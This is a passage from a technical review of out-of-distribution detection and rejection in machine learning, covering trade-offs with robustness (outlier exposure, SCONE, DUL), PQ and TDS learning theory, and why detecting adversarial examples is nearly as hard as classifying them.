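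## Does training for detection harm robustness, or the reverse?

Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it much worse at labelling noisy images of familiar things, although newer methods avoid most of this loss. Adding a detector to a finished classifier doesn't change the labels it assigns. Some kinds of robust training, but not all, make detection harder.

### Where a conflict could come from

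A detector has to respond to changes in the input, while a robust classifier has to ignore those that don't affect the label. Li and colleagues point out that designers choose architectures and augmentations that keep predictions the same when, for example, an object moves to another part of the picture. The better this works, the less the predictions change under covariate shift, which makes them a poor basis for detecting it.

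Detection and robustness are compatible in principle when the detector looks for new classes, since it should accept noisy images of known classes, such as cats. But a network trained to be unsure about images outside those classes, such as airplanes, may also become less sure about noisy images of cats.

Training for detection can harm robustness only if it changes the network. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compared four post-hoc detectors on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier labelled 96.1% of clean images and 87.4% of noisy ones correctly with all four, because the detectors didn't affect its labels. The detectors could still reject noisy images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but this measure of accuracy doesn't count those rejections.

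### The cost of outlier exposure

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, which penalises confident predictions on example outliers. The outliers were small photographs from a collection called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the TIN-597 photographs.

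It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. The tests covered 15 kinds of corruption and photographs of the same classes from two other collections. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too, so part of the drop may reflect a classifier that is worse overall.

Zhang and colleagues separated these effects better in their experiments. They fine-tuned a trained network for detection, using shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers. The table shows accuracy on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images and the average FPR95 over six sets of new classes.

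| Method | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, network unchanged | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Energy, network unchanged | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by almost 15 percentage points on noisy images but hardly at all on clean ones. Someone who tested only on clean images would see a large improvement in detection and miss the drop in accuracy on noisy images.

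Whether outlier exposure is worth using depends on the mix of inputs. Compared with the energy score on the unchanged network, it catches about 258 more of every 1,000 images from new classes but mislabels about 148 more of every 1,000 noisy images. If the detectors accept all the noisy images and both errors are equally bad, outlier exposure reduces total errors only when there are more than about 57 new-class images for every 100 noisy ones.

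Much of the loss seems avoidable even without a new method. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the outlier penalty. A weight of 0.0005 reduced the FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Raising the weight to the usual 0.5 reduced the FPR95 only slightly further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate to 18.5%. With energy-based fine-tuning, the smallest weight reduced the FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without reducing accuracy.

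The damage also depends on the type of corruption and the choice of outliers. Outlier exposure with the ImageNet outliers raised the error rate on images blurred as if through frosted glass from 42% to 82%, but slightly lowered it on images with altered contrast. On JPEG-compressed images, the error rate rose from 19% to 21% with the ImageNet outliers and to 41% with TIN-597. This may be because the network learns to associate some visual trait of the outliers, such as compression artefacts, with unfamiliarity, and so becomes less confident about known objects that share the trait.

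The conflict almost disappeared on larger photographs. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 800 as outliers, outlier exposure lowered noisy accuracy only from 74.8% to 74.7%. But it detected outliers slightly worse than the energy score did on the unchanged network, with an FPR95 of 53.6% compared with 51.9%. The result therefore doesn't show that detection on such images could be greatly improved without lowering noisy accuracy.

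### A lower bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for classifiers whose detector uses the highest softmax probability:

L ≥ C − √2 · E[√(D − log K)] − 2d

L is the average classification loss on covariate-shifted images, and K is the number of classes. D, the outlier exposure penalty on an image from a new class, is at least log K. E is the average over images from new classes, C is a constant that doesn't depend on the particular network, and d measures how differently networks of a given type can treat the two kinds of image.

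In words, if d is small, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly on new classes must have a high loss on shifted images of known classes. The proof has three steps:

1. A low penalty D means that predictions on new classes are close to even.
2. If d is small, predictions on the shifted images must be fairly even too.
3. Even predictions give the correct label a low probability, so the loss is high.

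The second step contains the important assumption. Two networks of the same type may differ more in their predicted probabilities on the shifted images than on the new classes, and d is the largest such gap for any pair. When d is small, a network that gives nearly even probabilities on airplanes must also give nearly even probabilities on noisy cats.

Zhang and colleagues consider a small d realistic because new classes can include almost anything, and the hardest ones to detect closely resemble known classes. A wolf, for example, may well look more like a blurred dog than an airplane does. But even with this resemblance, d can be close to its maximum of 1 if the type of network is flexible enough to treat wolves and blurred dogs independently.

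In that case the bound doesn't constrain the loss. With ten classes and one correct label per image, the proof gives a C of at most 0.8, so the bound is negative whenever d exceeds 0.4, and the loss can never be negative. The theorem describes a real risk for networks that treat the two kinds of image alike, but it doesn't prove that every network must trade one goal for the other.

The theorem also concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a noisy image of a cat a probability of 0.2 for "cat" and about 0.09 for each other label. Its loss is 1.61, compared with 0.01 if the probability were 0.99, but it picks the correct label in both cases. Fairly even predictions probably make mistakes more likely, since a small disturbance can put another label first, but we can't tell from the theorem how many mistakes to expect.

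Zhang and colleagues argue that energy-based fine-tuning makes predictions more even, although it doesn't directly train for this. To raise an outlier's energy, training lowers each logit at a rate proportional to its softmax probability, so the largest logit falls fastest and the prediction evens out. With the ImageNet outliers, this fine-tuning raised the average entropy on shifted CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05, and accuracy on noisy images fell by 8 points. With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

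### Methods that try to keep both

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) proposed SCONE, a method that learns from unlabelled images collected where the system operates. This "wild" data mixes ordinary images, shifted images of known classes and images of new classes, with nothing to indicate which is which. An earlier method, WOODS, trains a network to reject as many wild images as possible while accepting the labelled training images. If the wild data include noisy images of cats, a known class, WOODS therefore pushes the network towards rejecting them too.

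SCONE adds a safety margin η, which is a negative number:

minimise the share of wild images with E(x) ≤ 0, while keeping E(x) < η for almost all training images and the training error low

Here E(x) is the energy, and the detector rejects an image if its energy is above 0. Pushing the energy of the training images well below 0 should also lower the energy of images with similar features, such as noisy images of cats. WOODS is the special case with η = 0.

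Bai and colleagues analyse a simple version with two classes and logits of f/2 and −f/2. The energy is then −log(e^(f/2) + e^(−f/2)), so an energy below −2.02 means that f is above 4 or below −4. If noise can change f by at most 4, a correctly labelled training image with energy this low keeps its label when noise is added. To extend this to shifted images, the argument requires each one to have features close to those of a training image from the same class, and a classifier whose outputs change slowly between them. It also requires the two logits to sum to zero. An ordinary network could lower the energy by raising every logit equally, which would not protect the label.

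With wild data, SCONE raised accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images from 52.8% for WOODS to 84.7%. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy under corruption from 88.1% to 96.5%, and detection was almost perfect with either method. These are large gains, but WOODS is a weak baseline here because its objective treats the shifted images as ones to reject. SCONE was also trained on the same kinds of shift used in the test.

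SCONE did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it without that advantage, leaving shifted images of known classes out of its training data. It labelled 78.8% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, below both WOODS (80.1%) and the original network (87.4%). This is weak evidence about how SCONE performs as designed, but it does suggest that the margin alone doesn't protect accuracy.

Their own method, *decoupled uncertainty learning* (DUL), separates the signal for detection from the predicted probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αᵢ for each class, and the predicted probability of class i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all of them. A larger sum means the network is more certain about those probabilities. Outputs of (90, 10) and (9, 1) for "cat" and "dog" both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, but with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.09. A detector can therefore flag the second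 input as less familiar even though the prediction is the same.

DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier with three terms:

L = classification loss + λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p, p₀)

The second and third terms apply to outliers. In the second, h is the uncertainty about the probabilities, h₀ is its value before fine-tuning, and m is the required increase. The third penalises any difference between the new predicted probabilities p and the original ones p₀. If the effect of fine-tuning spreads from airplanes to noisy cats, it should therefore make the cats look less familiar without changing their predicted labels. An older method, DPN, also used this kind of output but pushed the predicted probabilities on outliers towards an even spread. Its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images fell by 2 or 8 points, depending on the outliers used.

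On CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet outliers, DUL had a noisy accuracy of 88.0% and an FPR95 of 5.9%. Its average error rate across 15 kinds of corruption was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for the original network. This is good evidence that detection can improve greatly on these small images without losing accuracy. On the 200 ImageNet classes, DUL also kept its accuracy, but its FPR95 of 49.1% was only 2.5 points better than the best detector's on the unchanged network.

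A further experiment supports their explanation of the loss. Adding DUL's penalty on changed predictions to energy-based fine-tuning raised accuracy on noisy inputs from 79.0% to 87.5%, while the FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure also restored accuracy on noisy inputs, but the FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6% because the penalty prevents the even predictions that outlier exposure depends on.

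DUL may still reject noisy cat images that it labels correctly, because its detector uses its uncertainty about the probabilities, and noise raised that uncertainty. The reported accuracies again do not account for rejections, so a fuller test would also measure coverage and selective risk on the noisy images.

Other joint methods use different information or change the network differently. CRoFT, which Lin Zhu and others introduced in 2024, fine-tunes vision-language models and penalises large gradients of the energy score on training images, on the theory that this also helps the classifier generalise. AHA, from the same year, has people label a few hundred wild images in the region where shifted known objects and new classes are hardest to tell apart, which supplies some of the information SCONE lacks. TrustLoRA trains separate small add-on modules for different kinds of failure, then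 combines them so that a designer can adjust the balance between them.

A system can also avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original classifier to predict labels and fine-tuning a copy only to detect unfamiliar inputs. It then has to run both networks on every input, which may be too slow or expensive for some uses.

### Does robust training make detection worse?

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines how training affects post-hoc detection by running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures. The eight test sets contained new classes or artificial images, such as ones that imitate a faulty sensor.

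Average detection performance improved with ImageNet accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training procedure, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Earlier studies had reported that more accurate classifiers are better at detection, but many compared different architectures, so a larger or better network could have improved both accuracy and detection.

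Gavrikov and Keuper had tested the same models for robustness, so the two sets of results can be combined. The table lists some of Gavrikov and Keuper's accuracies beside the average FPR95 from Krumpl and colleagues.

| Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 41.1% | 36.2% | 42% |
| AugMix | 50.8% | 41.0% | 41% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.5% | 46.8% | 41% |
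| Adversarial, changes up to 1/255 | 38.8% | 41.0% | 53% |
| Adversarial, changes up to 4/255 | 33.7% | 38.9% | 65% |

AugMix and DeepAugment made the network much more robust without apparent harm to detection. Adversarial training made detection worse, and the larger the permitted changes to the input, the worse it became. Robustness to corruption and detection of new classes can therefore improve or decline together, and the training procedure matters more than any general conflict between them.

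Some procedures that raise ordinary accuracy harm detection. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels, raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.6% but also raised the FPR95 to 59%. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

How much the training procedure affects detection depends on the detector. The combination of training procedure and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but it often did much worse on models trained with newer procedures, which change the activation patterns it relies on. GRAM, which compares feature statistics in many layers, was more stable. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7% lower than on the original model.

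The more stable detector may be worse at catching errors. On familiar images, GRAM separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.50, while top probability reached 0.85. A designer who changes the training procedure should therefore retest the detector on the new model, and on the kind of mistake it is meant to prevent.

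## Is rejecting inputs provably easier than predicting on them?

Rejecting inputs is provably easier than predicting on them if the learner has access to the unlabelled test inputs before choosing which ones to answer. Without that access, detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible too. Detecting small worst-case changes to an input is nearly as hard as predicting correctly despite them.

### Why no learner can predict everywhere

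Suppose a learner, meaning an algorithm that turns training data into a classifier, has to learn an interval on a line. Numbers inside the interval have the label 1, and all others have the label 0. The training inputs 3, 4 and 5 have the label 1, while 0 and 9 have the label 0. The intervals from 3 to 5 and from 1 to 8 both fit these examples. If every test input is 7, a classifier that answers 0 is always wrong when the true interval is 1 to 8, and one that answers 1 is always wrong when it is 3 to 5.

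The examples don't determine the labels between 0 and 3 or between 5 and 9. A learner that rejects inputs in these two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors, whichever interval is the true one.

A low error rate in training doesn't solve the problem either. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that the test distribution may concentrate on a classifier's mistakes. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million will get every test example wrong if the test set consists of copies of that photograph.

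A second interval example shows how unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, all labelled 0. The true interval could lie in any of the gaps between them. If the learner rejected every gap, it would make no errors but answer almost nothing. Now suppose it also gets 20 unlabelled test inputs, 12 of them between 6 and 7 and at most two in any other gap. It can reject the numbers between 6 and 7 and answer 0 everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most two errors on these test inputs.

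### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues generalised this idea into a model called *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. An unknown rule f gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1, and stays the same in training and in use. It belongs to a known class of rules, such as all intervals. The learner gets n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. For any P and Q, it must with high probability achieve

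share of P inputs rejected + share of Q inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε

A learner that rejects everything fails because of the first term, and one that answers everything can fail because of the second.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on P, since users care about Q. But no learner can promise few rejections on Q, because sometimes it should reject most of the test inputs, as in the second interval example. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove is

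rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds because we can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability TV(P, Q). If a learner rejects 1% of inputs from P and the distance is 0.2, it rejects at most 21% of inputs from Q.

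This bound may be worthless for noisy cat photographs. If the noise produces pixel values that never occur in clean photographs, the distance is 1, and the guarantee allows the learner to reject every noisy cat. The error term can also be much lower than selective risk, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not just the answered ones. A learner that answers 2% of the test inputs and gets half of those answers wrong has an error term of 1% but a selective risk of 50%.

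### How Rejectron works

Their algorithm for PQ learning, *Rejectron*, looks for test inputs on which the training data leave room for disagreement:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Search the class for an alternative c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
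4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

In the second interval example, h might always answer 0. The best alternative is an interval that covers the 12 test inputs between 6 and 7, so it disagrees with h on 60% of the test set. With ε = 10%, Rejectron rejects the inputs in that interval. The next alternative can cover at most two of the 20 test inputs, or 10%, so the algorithm stops.

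An ordinary training algorithm can carry out the search in step 2. It is given the training examples with h's labels, each repeated n + 1 times, and the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's labels. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the alternative that step 2 needs. Because of the repetitions, disagreeing with h on a single training example adds n + 1 errors, which is more than a classifier could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs.

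The errors are few because the true rule f is a possible alternative to h. It agrees with h on the training examples, assuming h fits them perfectly. If h still answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs wrongly, f would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

Rejectron should reject few new inputs from P, because its final rejection rule is simple and accepts all n training examples. It accepts them because h and every alternative agree on all of them. The rule is simple because each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds and the rule combines fewer than 1/ε alternatives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it rejects at most a share of about d/(nε) of new inputs from P, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals,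 d is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one.

A small ε therefore means fewer errors but more rejections. The two limits are equal when ε = d/(nε), which gives

ε = √(d/n)

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. Without distribution shift, ordinary learning has an error rate of order d/n. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, √(d/n) is 0.01, a hundred times larger than d/n. Halving √(d/n) takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many for d/n.

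The exact bound is even looser. With the same d and n, it guarantees at 99% confidence that Rejectron rejects at most about 10% of inputs from P and mislabels at most about 20% of inputs from Q. For a large neural network, whose VC dimension can exceed the number of training examples, the bound guarantees nothing useful. Rejectron may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

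Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters, training on lower-case letters only and testing on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. They used URejectron, a variant that needs no labels and looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It reached high accuracy on the letters it classified, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. URejectron can reject inputs unnecessarily because it considers classifiers that the training labels would have ruled out.

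### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Rejectron needs a sample of the test inputs before it can decide which to reject, so it suits systems that process inputs in batches or check their earlier answers. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a detector of offensive images could run daily and flag its rejections for inspection. The method is unsuitable for a self-driving car encountering snow for the first time, because the car must act before it can collect a sample.

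The labelling rule must also stay the same and belong to the known class. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for some errors that no rule in the class can avoid. But if the best rule has an error rate of η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below order √η. With η = 1%, this is around 10%.

Finally, in this model, every input has a correct label. It is therefore a theory of covariate shift and doesn't cover an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Rejectron would accept the airplane if every classifier that fits the training data labeled it "cat", because it rejects an input only when it finds such classifiers that disagree on the label.

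Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when it would mainly reject inputs from one group of people. Commercial systems that classified gender from faces were highly inaccurate for people with darker skin, probably because their training data contained mostly lighter-skinned faces. Rejecting the underrepresented faces would replace one inequity with another, so they recommend collecting more varied data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

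### The computational cost of rejecting

Rejectron needs few examples, but the search in step 2 can take a very long time. The artificial dataset may have labels that no classifier in the class fits, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors on such data is computationally hard even for simple classes.

A learner that trains a classifier to separate training inputs from test inputs, then rejects whatever clearly comes from the test set, can miss inputs it should reject. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows this with four points. Suppose every classifier in the class divides a plane by a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test set adds another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner should reject the new pair. But any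 line through the origin that avoids u and −u puts them on opposite sides, so no such line can separate the training inputs from the new ones.

Their algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first splits the inputs by predicted label. If u and v are in one part and −u and −v are in the other, a line through the origin can separate u from v within the first part. The algorithm then rejects inputs in each part that clearly come from the test set. This only requires a learner that strictly limits one kind of mistake, here wrongly rejecting inputs from P. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this kind of learning, up to a reasonable increase in running time.

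PQ learning can still be harder than ordinary prediction without shift. A *conjunction* is a rule such as "the animal has whiskers and retractable claws", and computers can learn conjunctions efficiently when training and test data come from the same distribution. Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also provide an efficient way to learn rules that join many conjunctions with "or", which nobody had found despite decades of work.

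### Rejecting a whole test set

In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), the learner gets the same data but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, it outputs a classifier with error at most ε on Q. It must accept if P and Q are the same.

Learning with the option to reject the whole test set is no harder than PQ learning, because we can run a PQ learner and reject the whole set if it rejects too many of the inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two tasks are computationally equivalent if the learner has to work for every training distribution, even though only PQ learning requires it to identify which inputs are the problem.

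The proof turns a TDS learner into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner can use its classifier on every input. If it rejects the test set, that decision contains some information about individual inputs. Suppose the TDS learner takes 100 test inputs at a time, and accepts 99% of batches from P but only 39% of batches from Q. If we replace the inputs in a batch from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 60 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.6 points or more. The learner's decision at that step is therefore a very weak test of whether a single input came from P or Q.

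Klivans and colleagues combine many of these weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again within each region. They continue until every region meets one of three conditions:

- The TDS learner accepts the region, so its classifier can answer there.
- Almost all inputs in the region come from the test set, so the PQ learner rejects them.
- Almost all inputs in the region come from the training distribution, so wrong answers there affect few test inputs.

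Known difficulties with PQ learning therefore also apply to rejecting a whole test set. For example, *halfspaces* label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they are on. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces would also give an efficient way to learn intersections of many halfspaces without shift. Klivans and colleagues describe efficiently learning the intersection of even two halfspaces as a long-standing open question.

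These results concern the worst possible training distribution, but learners can be efficient when the training data are well behaved. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives PQ learners for halfspaces and other simple classes when the training inputs follow, for example, a Gaussian distribution. For a fixed accuracy, the running time grows as a power of the number of features instead of exponentially. The learner looks for regions where nearly all the test inputs are outliers. For instance, if the average square of a feature is 1 in training but 50 in the test set, the inputs for which that square is very large are mostly outliers, and the learner can reject them without losing many ordinary inputs.

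Earlier TDS learners could reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift. Goel and colleagues also fix this, with learners that accept test sets whose total variation distance from the training distribution is up to order ε.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to neural networks. The method makes no assumptions about the test inputs, and it runs in polynomial time for some networks with one hidden layer. The running time increases steeply with the number of layers, so the result is still far from a guarantee for modern image classifiers.

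Another way to avoid the hardness results is to let the learner query the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces in this setting. Suppose the true label is the sign of w·x, and the learner has used its queries to find an estimate ŵ within 0.1 of w. For any input x of length one, w·x and ŵ·x then differ by at most 0.1. If the learner predicts only when ŵ·x is above 0.2 or below −0.2, every prediction is correct. The full algorithm repeatedly rescales the inputs so that enough of them lie far from the boundary.

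### When the labels may change

Without test labels, no learner can detect whether the labelling rule has changed. Suppose the test inputs look exactly like the training inputs but all their labels have flipped. A TDS learner has to accept this test set, even though a classifier that was almost always right in training will misclassify nearly all of it.

Guarantees that allow the labels to change therefore include a term λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. In the flipped example λ is 100%, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on test error. A learner generally can't estimate λ without test labels, and in the worst case every guarantee must include it.

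Earlier TDS learners with noisy labels guaranteed a test error of at most λ plus the lowest achievable training error, plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the training error term. If the same classifier is the best on both distributions and has an error of 2% on each, λ is 4%, and the limit falls from 6% plus ε to 4% plus ε. Stavropoulos also shows that this stronger form of TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels, even though the learner can reject.

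### Stopping in the middle of a task

A system that takes a series of actions can reject by stopping. *Learning When to Stop* extends Rejectron to policies, which choose an action in each state. The learner gets recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, and recordings of only the same expert's states in the test environment. For a self-driving car, the test recordings could be dashcam videos from a new city without the steering commands.

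The learner must output a policy and a stopping rule that meet two requirements. *Completeness* means the policy rarely stops in the training environment. *Soundness* means that in the test environment, the policy's expected cost before stopping is at most ε higher than the expert's cost over the same period.

The algorithm, *SeqRejectron*, first finds all policies that match the expert's recorded actions in training. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators, stopping as soon as any validator would choose a different action. It uses recordings from the test environment to help choose validators that will make it stop in time. If we allow it to stop too late on at most 10% of these recordings on average, ten validators per sampled set are enough, however long the task is. It then combines several sets to make the guarantee more reliable.

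Applying Rejectron separately to every step would be much less efficient. Under the standard analysis, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as many as a one-step task. SeqRejectron avoids this factor by evaluating whole sequences of actions. The length of the task then affects the number of examples only through the maximum total cost and the size of the policy class.

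The theorem assigns no loss to anything that happens after the policy stops. This is reasonable if a car can pull over safely, but not if it stops in a motorway lane. The theorem also requires that the expert has already been recorded driving in the new environment.

### When a detector never sees OOD inputs

Most detectors have no test inputs to learn from. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether more training data eventually makes such a detector nearly as good as the best one in its hypothesis class, whatever the unknown classes are.

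They prove that the answer is no if ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose an image is equally common among ID and OOD inputs. The system should accept it if 1% of all inputs are OOD, but reject it if 99% are. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which decision is right.

Measuring detection by AUROC removes the dependence on how common OOD inputs are, but detection is still not learnable in general. As in the earlier example with normally distributed numbers, the best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which a detector cannot learn from familiar data.

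Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for ID and OOD inputs that never overlap. In this case, learning is possible for detectors based on standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so meeting it helps little in practice.

Fang and colleagues' positive results require a more favourable set of possible shifts. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one classifier can be close to optimal on the ID data and all the possible OOD data at once. They consider this condition realistic for far-OOD images that differ clearly in both class and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which fits how detector rankings change between benchmarks.

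In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen one of the negative results and add several positive ones. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned, even if the detector can be any function and the learner can choose when to stop drawing examples. Suppose the familiar inputs are either spread evenly from 0 to 1 or limited to an enormous number of scattered points in that range, with OOD inputs at a point between them. No fixed number of examples can rule out the second case. The detector has to accept numbers it has never seen in the first case, but doing so in the second could make it accept every OOD input.

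If a share α of inputs is OOD, no learner in this setting can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). With α = 10%, this limit is 9%, while a system that accepts every input has an error rate of 10%.

The table shows which additional assumptions make detection learnable. "Fixed sample size" means the learner knows in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy, whatever the ID distribution is.

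| Assumption | Learnable | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for ID or OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and ID inputs fill a convex region | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
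| The same, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

If the minimum distance τ between ID and OOD inputs is known, the learner can simply accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer and fewer ID inputs as the training data grow. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

Smoothness works for a similar reason. The density of OOD inputs is zero at any familiar input and, if smooth, can't rise quickly nearby, so few OOD inputs can be close to a familiar one. Near-OOD detection is therefore learnable under some conditions, even without a gap between familiar and OOD inputs.

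Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have such properties. This is plausible, but a learnable problem can still require too many examples. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide gives 10 billion cells, and a rule that accepts inputs near training examples may need examples in a large share of them. The distance τ also has to be known and meaningful, and no such distance separates wolves from dogs if a network gives them the same features.

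### Small worst-case changes

For small changes to an input, there is a direct comparison between detection and prediction. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers the worst change up to a given size. A detector is *robust* to changes of size e on an input x with label y if

- it answers y on x itself, and
- on every input within distance e of x, it either answers y or rejects.

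A classifier that can't reject is robust to changes of up to e/2 on x if it answers with the correct label y on every input within distance e/2 of x. Tramèr proves that any robust detector can be turned into such a classifier. The new classifier runs the detector on each input x̂ and, if the detector answers, gives the same answer. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any input x′ within e/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer on x′.

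To prove that this works, suppose the detector is robust on x and that x̂ is within e/2 of x. If the detector answers on x̂, the answer must be y, because x̂ is within e of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

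The detector's output on x′ must therefore also be y. The classifier is robust on every input where the detector is, so if the detector is robust on 75% of inputs, the classifier is too.

Suppose a cat is at 0 on a line and e = 2. The detector answers "cat" from −0.5 to 0.5 and rejects everything else between −2 and 2. If the classifier receives 0.9, which the detector rejects, it searches from −0.1 to 1.9, finds an accepted input such as 0.4, and answers "cat".

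Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reverse also holds for ordinary distances between images. A classifier robust to changes of size e/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of size e. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within e/2. Ignoring computation, detection is therefore easier by a factor of two in the size of the change.

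That exception matters because searching all inputs within a given distance is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast robust detector where no fast robust classifier exists. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers.

Tramèr also used the theorem to check whether the results reported for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% for changes of length up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes of length up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues was also among the 12.

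Such a result probably means that the evaluation missed the worst changes, although it could be a breakthrough. Most of the 14 papers tested only a fixed set of changes, and later tests showed that several of the detectors were not robust. Methods with a mathematical proof of robustness fit the theorem much better. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 of the pixel range, and a detector had 37% for changes up to twice that size.

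### Why the results do not contradict each other

Rejection looks easy in some of these theorems and impossible or hard in others because their assumptions differ.

| Result | Test inputs seen in advance | Shifts covered | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Unlabelled sample | Any change of inputs, same labelling rule | Wrong answers on Q, rejections on P |
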